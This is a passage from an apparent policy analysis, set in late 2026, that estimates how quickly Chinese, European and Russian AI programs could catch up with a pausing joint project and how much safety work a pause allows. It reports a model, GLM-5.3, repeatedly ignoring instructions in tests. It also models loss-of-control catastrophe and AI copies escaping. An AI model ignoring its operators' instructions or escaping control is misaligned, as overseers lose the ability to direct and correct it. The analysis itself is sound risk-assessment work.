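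AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some of the areas it covers doubles about every eight months, which is another reason to repeat such tests often. At that pace, performance would double twice between a test in August 2025 and December 2026.

Developers of closed models can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests and ban users. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on someone else's computer. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but this did little to slow the testers.

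Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for several small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after substantial retraining on such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. Specialist knowledge about pathogens, unlike skill at attacking software, is fairly easy to separate from everything else a customer wants.

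Filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it during a conversation. A user with a search tool may not need a capable general model to have memorised much. Filtering also works only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it.

To turn a model's advice into a weapon, someone would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These controls work the same way whether the advice came from the best model or one that is two years old.

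### Loss of control after the leader has finished

Irregular also found, in tests separate from the attack scenarios, that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This shows that a program can have trouble directing its AI while still behind the frontier, though ignoring instructions is far less serious than being impossible to stop.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan simulates what could happen if such problems grew much worse. A catastrophe in the simulation is either a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The chance of one in any month depends on how capable each side's AI is, how fast it is advancing and how much safety research that side has done. Both sides pause for 24 months while continuing their safety research, then restart and work toward AI that beats top human experts.

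The probability of catastrophe is 7% if the first side to finish ends the danger from both, and 79% if the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too.

Almost all of the difference arises after the leader succeeds. The leader gets through safely in 93% of cases, but the overall chance of survival is only 21%. Dividing 0.21 by 0.93 gives 0.23, so after the leader finishes safely, there is still a 77% chance of catastrophe from the follower. The follower still has to go through the last and most dangerous part of development, and its safety research is weaker than the leader's.

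The 7% also depends on fast progress. If going from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe, even if all danger ends when the leader arrives.

The comparison is worse for an outside program because it has not agreed to any pause. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe rises from 29% to 94% when the leader's arrival no longer ends the danger.

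Using the leader's AI to end the danger would be difficult. The joint project would have to trust that AI enough to use it against another state's program. The AI would then have to find every dangerous system the outsider has, including copies, and stop them all before one escaped or the outsider retaliated. This is at least imaginable if the program runs in a few known data centres, but much harder to imagine if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

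Using force would also break the promise in Forethought's draft terms to respect the sovereignty of cooperating non-members. An outsider that expected the project to shut its program down when the race ended would have more to fear from losing, and so more reason to take risks.

The leader might instead end the danger peacefully by offering the outsider a safe and equally useful AI in exchange for stopping its own program. The outsider would have to believe that the AI was safe and that the project couldn't later turn it off or use it to spy on its new owner. A state that stayed out of the project from the start may find this hard to believe.

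An alternative to stopping the outsider is to make its AI safer. In the case with the 94% chance, the figure falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's was at full speed. It falls to 47% if the follower keeps its weaker research but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Both are terrible odds, but publishing safety research is a far more modest step than disabling another country's AI. Publishing would help most when the outsider is going to build the system anyway, since a cautious outsider may decide to deploy because its AI is safer.

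### A deadline for defences

When the joint project can't prevent an outsider from crossing a threshold, it can still prepare for the date. The time available is

preparation time = date the outsider crosses − date defenders see the danger coming.

In the example at the start of this section, the outsider that kept pace crosses in January 2028. Defenders have 12 months if evaluators can forecast the danger in January 2027, six if nobody notices until the project itself crosses in July, and three if poor testing delays discovery until October.

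The formula doesn't require the project to be further ahead when the outsider crosses the threshold. That crossing is a deadline for having defences in place, unlike a contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a faster rival is a reason to go faster. A hospital that has repaired its network by January is just as well protected if the project made no progress that autumn.

Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer and argues that governments should concentrate on using it well. In Toner's account, a policy aimed at the frontier can focus on a few developers with enormous computing clusters, while one aimed at a fixed capability has to cover more and more people as costs fall. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

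Toner compares permanent restrictions on dangerous AI to nuclear controls in a world where bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's examples of what to do instead include helping operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, the examples include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as a sketch, not as an expert's recommendations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced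 AI*, a 2024 paper, similarly argues for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

A government can make the buffer end later by delaying the spread of a capability for a while, and Toner thinks the existing gap between closed models and their open equivalents is valuable for this reason. It can also make the buffer start earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with a risky task. In Toner's view, the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI gave its warning in early 2025.

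The main difficulty is that real buffers are short. In 2026, four to seven months was enough to fix thousands of software flaws, but it isn't enough to train every hospital and water company to install the fixes. New vaccines and the factories to make them often take years. If ability in biology follows general ability, most of the buffer Toner described is already gone. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short to prevent huge damage, especially if several threats arrive at once, and says that the argument doesn't cover loss of control.

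### Whether a deadline makes the leader hurry

A deadline could bring back the pressure to race in another form. The joint project might want a more advanced model before the outsider crosses the threshold, because the best defence against AI is often better AI. Pilz and colleagues say that this defence depends on the gap between the defenders' models and those that have spread, and that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability. A project that slowed down might then reach the deadline with little advantage over the outsider.

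The strength of this objection depends on where the outsider's progress comes from. The table compares two outsiders in the earlier example, which began in January 2027 with the project 12 points below the threshold. One outsider copies whatever the project did six months earlier. The other relies on its own research and gains 2 points a month regardless of what the project does.

| Project's pace (points a month) | Project crosses | Outsider that copies crosses | Outsider with its own research crosses |
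|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | April 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2 | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| 1 | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2028 |

Hurrying doesn't help the project against an outsider that copies it. However fast the project goes, it has a model above the threshold for six months before the outsider does, so going faster only means the outsider gets there sooner. Going slower gives defenders more time.

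Moving faster does give the project a longer head start over the outsider with its own research. At 4 points a month, the project has a model above the threshold nine months before the outsider does. At 2 points the lead is six months, and at 1 point both cross in the same month. If defenders need that model to find the flaws or design the treatments, slowing down too much would leave them with no head start.

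But defences that don't need the model, such as better security training, DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment, can begin in January 2027, as soon as anyone can forecast the danger. Against an outsider with its own research, defenders have 12 months for this work in every row, and a faster project doesn't help them with it. The case for hurrying therefore applies only to defences that need more advanced AI, and only against an outsider that doesn't depend on the project's work.

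Even then, defenders may have other shortages. The NCSC's account of autumn 2026 suggests many organisations lacked the staff to install fixes they already had. A project in that position would do more good by lending chips and staff to defenders than by training its next model a few months earlier.

A pause for safety research has a related problem. Pilz and colleagues point out that during a long pause, falling costs let more and more developers build the systems that worried the leaders, including ones nobody can control. Stopping therefore delays the danger only until the first of those developers builds such a system. This is a reason to use a pause well and end it before then, though it doesn't by itself mean the pause should be short.

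A deadline is hardest to distinguish from a race when the danger is loss of control. If only a more powerful AI could contain an outsider's uncontrolled one, the project would have to finish first, and the deadline would become a race. A project that doubts it could contain the outsider's AI this way would do better to spend its time making that AI safer. Anyone who wants the project to hurry because of a program that will never overtake it should be able to say what defence hurrying would provide.

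## Three outside programs assessed at different distances

Suppose a joint project holds the frontier as it stands in December 2026, and three programs remain outside it: a leading Chinese laboratory, a European developer, and a Russian program under sanctions. The Chinese laboratory is closest to the frontier and the Russian program is furthest behind, but there is less independent evidence about the Russian program than about the Chinese laboratory.

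### The arithmetic

Under Gan's constant-speed formula, a follower that has been keeping pace takes 1.5 times its lag to catch up if 58% of its progress comes from diffusion, and twice its lag if 80% does. A follower 24 months behind would take 36 to 48 months. For each program below, the range of catch-up times runs from 1.5 times the shortest plausible lag to twice the longest plausible lag.

These figures assume that the follower's own research never speeds up. If it grows at a rate g each month, the formula becomes

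catch-up time = ln(1 + (g + δ)G₀/a) / (g + δ),

where the initial gap G₀ and the diffusion rate δ are as before, and a is now only the starting speed of the follower's own research. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year, which makes g about 0.058. In the case that gave 48 months, δ is 0.033 and G₀/a is 118 months. Then (g + δ)G₀/a is 0.091 × 118 = 10.7, and ln(11.7)/0.091 is about 27 months. The case that gave 36 months falls to 21. A close follower gains much less from this, because its compute has less time to grow: a catch-up time of 6 months for a 4-month lag falls only to 5.3.

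As in the earlier example, the project needs two months to notice a surprise and three to restart. Six months of safety work therefore requires a catch-up time of more than 11 months, 12 months of work requires more than 17, and 24 months requires more than 29.

A follower that is losing ground needs a separate estimate, because it crosses the gap more slowly than the leader opened it. If the leader was moving at a steady speed and diffusion supplied the same 58 to 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stopped, then

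catch-up time = (1.5 to 2) × lag × (leader's speed / follower's speed).

A program 24 months behind and moving at half the leader's speed would need 72 to 96 months.

### A leading Chinese laboratory

Most measured lags for Chinese models, including Epoch AI's average, fall between 4 and 8 months. That puts catch-up time at 6 months (4 × 1.5) to 16 months (8 × 2), or 5 to 13 months if the laboratory's research speeds up.

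Even 16 months is less than the 17 that a year of safety work requires, so the project can't spend a year on it, let alone two. Six months of safety work requires 11 months. A laboratory six months behind needs 9 months to catch up if diffusion supplies 58% of its progress and 12 months if it supplies 80%, so the project has enough time only in the second case.

Analysts are likely to make two opposite mistakes about the laboratory. They may think it is closer than it is, because Chinese models do best on public benchmarks and the project's own best models may be unreleased. They may also underestimate how quickly it could speed up. If the government pooled the country's chips, the laboratory could have about a fifth as much compute as the United States. Its research speed would then be about 45% of the leader's, by Gan's square-root rule. If it were six months behind, it would catch up in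 about seven and a half months, leaving the project two and a half months for safety work.

If the frontier keeps moving and the laboratory keeps pace, it will reach today's frontier between April and August 2027. If the project stopped today, the laboratory would have less and less to copy, and at a constant speed it would reach that frontier between June 2027 and April 2028. Stopping would therefore also give defenders some extra time.

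### A European developer

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and say that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Their evidence stops in November 2025, so it needs checking against a newer model.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral launched as a preview on 6 October 2026, is probably the strongest European model. Mistral reports a blind test in which professional annotators rated code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. Mistral Large 4 scored 3.74, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 3.59, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 4.22. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July, and Mistral's preview came 2.7 months later. If the two models are roughly level overall, Mistral's lag was about 7 to 8 months.

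One test of coding quality, commissioned by the developer, is a weak basis for estimating general capability. But Sber, the Russian bank that makes a competing model and had no obvious reason to favor Mistral, also ranked Mistral Large 4 above two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1, on a test of command-line work.

An older comparison gives a similar lag. Epoch AI scores Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, at 134.9, about the same as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was six and a half months older. The Mistral score has a wide uncertainty range, from 125 to 136. Still, these figures show no sign that Europe's best developer is falling further behind, so the formula for a follower keeping pace seems reasonable.

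A lag of 6 to 12 months gives a catch-up time between 6 × 1.5 = 9 months and 12 × 2 = 24 months, or 8 to 17 months with growing compute. Most of that range leaves enough time for six months of safety work. A year of safety work is possible only if the lag is near the top of its range, and two years isn't possible.

Mistral's small amount of compute is the reason to expect it to depend heavily on diffusion. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, in its own European data centres. ifeng's *消失的大国* (2026), an article about Russia's place in AI, says training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of top chips. If the leader has 300,000 comparable chips, 3,800 is 1.3% of its compute, which would give Mistral about 11% of the leader's research speed. That is close to Gan's baseline follower, which gets most of its progress from diffusion.

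If Europe pooled all its compute, it would have 5% of the world total against 75% for the United States, or about a fifteenth as much. Its research would then run at roughly a quarter of the US speed, and in Gan's comparison pooling would cut the catch-up time for a six-month lag from 12 months to about nine. Mistral may have more chips than it used for one model, so pooling could save less time than this.

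Analysts are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how close a European developer is to the frontier. Mistral Large 4 scores 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it, and Mistral says this is the highest score of any model. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that Europe had overtaken the frontier in cyber security. A joint project could avoid this mistake by running the test on versions of its own models that don't refuse.

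Mistral also has a commercial reason to look close to the leading AI programs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Those customers need a model good enough to replace a closed one.

### Russia's program

Sberbank makes GigaChat, the most prominent Russian family of models. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that the lag would probably persist. Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026) reports his explanation that the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, and that this takes a lot of computing power.

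Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, gave the same figure in October and added that Russia was perhaps 12 months behind the best American models. He blamed limited access to advanced AI chips (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*).

The Russian program's lag may be longer than twelve months. Sber said GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, its flagship of July 2026, came close to DeepSeek V3.2 on several measures, according to IT Brief UK. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V3.2 at 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, at 144.9. If Sber is right, GigaChat was about 15 months behind. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek V3.2 runs from 141.0, the score of a model from January 2025, to 147.2, just below the score of one from July 2025, so the lag could be anywhere from 12 to 18 months.

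The gap could also be longer than that. Sber, which publishes its models under the name ai-sage, notes in the model's documentation, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, that the comparison used the instruct version of DeepSeek V3.2, which answers without reasoning at length and is probably weaker than the reasoning version. Sber also ran the tests itself. A range of 12 to 24 months allows for both problems and for any unreleased models the joint project has.

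Sber's next model, GigaChat 4, came out on 26 November 2026, and the published details give an idea of the compute behind it. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, gives about 41 billion active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and a target of about 20 trillion training tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic steps per active parameter per token, so

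6 × (41 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = about 4.9 × 10^24 steps.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, took almost the same amount of compute to train as Sber's largest model. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Sber's largest model therefore took about a hundredth of the compute that xAI may have used 16 months earlier. If Sber has a hundredth of the leader's compute overall, the square-root rule gives it a tenth of the leader's research speed.

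The public list of Russia's main supercomputers is consistent with this. According to ifeng, Sber and the internet company Yandex built theirs before sanctions tightened, mostly with Nvidia's older A100 and V100 chips, and the best of them has dropped out of the world's top hundred. But Sber is evidently still finding more compute. The same calculation for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, with 28 billion active parameters and about 11 trillion tokens, gives 1.8 × 10^24 steps, about 2.7 times as many as for the earlier model.

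If Russia is 12 to 24 months behind, it would take between 18 months (12 × 1.5) and 48 months (24 × 2) to catch up at constant speed, or 13 to 27 months if its research capacity doubles every year. Either way, the project has time for six months of safety work, and probably for a year. It would have time for two years only if Russia's lag is long and its compute grows slowly.

Whether Russia is keeping pace is uncertain. GigaChat 4 scored 71.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test mentioned above, up from 30.3% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which is a very fast improvement. But chip shortages could slow Russia down as the frontier moves to larger training runs. If Russia's progress fell to half the leader's speed, the range would double to 36 to 96 months, and Russia would reach today's frontier between December 2028 and December 2030 instead of between December 2027 and December 2028.

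People are likely to overestimate how close Russia is, partly because of statements from Sber. In late October 2026, Dmitry Solntsev, who heads the bank's Siberian division, said that GigaChat was only about a month behind the latest DeepSeek model (Век, *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка*, 2026). In the previous five weeks, Gref and Frolov had both put the lag at six months, though they were referring to Chinese models in general.

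GigaChat 4's results could support either figure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it beat DeepSeek 4.1 by 71.3% to 61.8%, but on a test of difficult academic questions it lost by 23.9% to 43.4%. Antipov points out that Sber's developers chose the method for all these comparisons and that the results need independent checking. The Terminal-Bench result still matters because programming is one of the skills that speed up AI research.

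### When borrowed models make a program look closer

A state with few chips can download a nearly modern model in an afternoon. If its engineers train the model a little further on their own language and give it a national name, it will score about as well as the original, so the state's measured lag will mostly be the lag of whoever published the weights.

Suppose the downloaded model is 12 points, or six months, behind a leader that gains 2 points a month. An analyst using the usual ratio would estimate that catching up takes 9 to 12 months. But if the state's own research runs at a tenth of the leader's speed, it adds only 0.2 points a month. If the state had no better model to download and nothing else to copy, it would need 60 months to gain 12 points, or about 26 if its research speed doubled every year.

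GigaChat doesn't appear to be another developer's model under a new name. ai-sage describes an earlier version, GigaChat 3 Ultra, as inspired by DeepSeek V3 but trained from scratch on Sber's own data. For GigaChat 4, Sber published the base model and intermediate results from training along with the finished model, so outsiders have a way to check such a claim.

However, Sber has borrowed designs. Antipov reports that GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which lets a model pick out the most relevant parts of a long text instead of repeatedly processing all of it. A press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), calls the architecture proprietary. Both descriptions could be accurate if Sber combined DeepSeek's method with its own work, but someone who read only the press release would overestimate how much Sber had invented.

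A developer that borrows a design must still gather data and pay for training, so it catches up more slowly than one that borrows weights. But it needs fewer experiments, which Gref says are what Russia can least afford. A program like this could stay a fairly steady distance behind DeepSeek for years without being able to pass it. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its methods, analysts would find out how much of Sber's progress was its own.

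Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch, and it publishes the model's weights, so it isn't simply repackaging someone else's model. But if the square-root rule is even roughly right, Mistral has so little compute that it too must be learning a great deal from other developers.

### The results

The verdicts below allow for both constant and growing research speed. "Probably" means that the middle of the range supports the verdict but one end doesn't.

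| | Leading Chinese laboratory | European developer | Russian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 4 to 8 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |
| Catch-up time at constant research speed | 6 to 16 months | 9 to 24 months | 18 to 48 months |
| Catch-up time if research speed doubles yearly | 5 to 13 months | 8 to 17 months | 13 to 27 months |
| Time for 6 months of safety work (needs over 11) | Could go either way | Probably | Yes |
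| Time for 12 months (needs over 17) | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Time for 24 months (needs over 29) | No | No | Probably not |
| Likely misjudgment | Too close now, too slow to speed up | Too close, especially in cyber security | Too close, from the developer's claims and borrowed designs |
| Reaches today's frontier if it keeps pace | April to August 2027 | June to December 2027 | December 2027 to December 2028 |

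The dates in the last row are for each program's own models. If the Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model that reaches today's frontier, Russia and everyone else will have it the same day, possibly as early as April 2027. That is the date to plan for when defending against a dangerous capability the frontier gained this month, even though Russia's own research may be more than a year from reaching it.

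### Which inputs would change each verdict

Even with any plausible correction, the Chinese laboratory is too close behind to allow the year of safety work. At constant speed, its lag would have to be at least 8.5 months if diffusion supplies 80% of its progress, and 11.3 months if it supplies 58%. With growing compute, the required lags are about 12 and 17 months. Tighter chip controls alone would not delay the laboratory much in the short run. In Gan's model, halving the growth of a follower's research capacity lengthens a 12-month catch-up time by only 1.3 months.

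The result for a laboratory six months behind is much easier to change, and the project controls one of the inputs. If the project could notice a surprise and restart in two months instead of five, it would need the laboratory to take at least 8 months to catch up, instead of 11. Catching up from six months behind takes 9 to 12 months at constant speed and about 7.6 to 10 with growing compute, so the project would pass across almost all of that range. It could prepare for a faster restart by keeping a research team and some chips ready throughout the pause.

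The Artificial Analysis index put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. A lag that short would give a catch-up time of about two to three months, leaving the project no time for a full stop. scaling01 has good reasons for distrusting the index as a measure of general capability, but someone who thinks agent tasks are what matter for AI research might reasonably give it more weight.

Hostility matters most for the European developer. The test assumes a rival that would do anything to win, but a European government may not think that a joint project's success would be a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, an enmity of 0.5 halves the catch-up time that safety work requires. A year of safety work would then require a catch-up time of 11 months (6 plus the 5-month response), and most of the European range is longer than that. Two years would require 17 months, which is possible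 near the top of the range.

Nobody has measured enmity, so it is too early to count on the extra time, but this is a reason to find out what European governments fear. Inviting them to join might also remove the problem. Forethought's suggested founders already include the Netherlands and Germany, though not France, where Mistral is based.

For Russia, the harder cases depend on how fast compute grows. If Russian research capacity stays flat, even the shortest catch-up time in the range, 18 months, is just enough for a year of safety work, and a lag of 14.5 to 19.3 months would be enough for two years, depending on diffusion. If capacity doubles every year, a year of safety work requires a lag of about 12 to 17 months, and two years requires at least 27 months. No one has good reason to believe Russia's lag is that long. The larger training run behind GigaChat 4 makes flat capacity look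 unlikely.

The project also has to watch what Chinese laboratories publish, because a Russian team that would otherwise need 13 months or more to reach the frontier could download a frontier model instead. If the Chinese laboratory catches up with a stopped project in 9 months and releases the weights, Russia catches up in 9 months too. To go further, Russia would have to wait for the next release or rely on its own research, at perhaps a tenth of the leader's speed. The pressure to hurry would therefore come almost entirely from the Chinese laboratory, and adding Russia as a second competitor would count the same progress twice.
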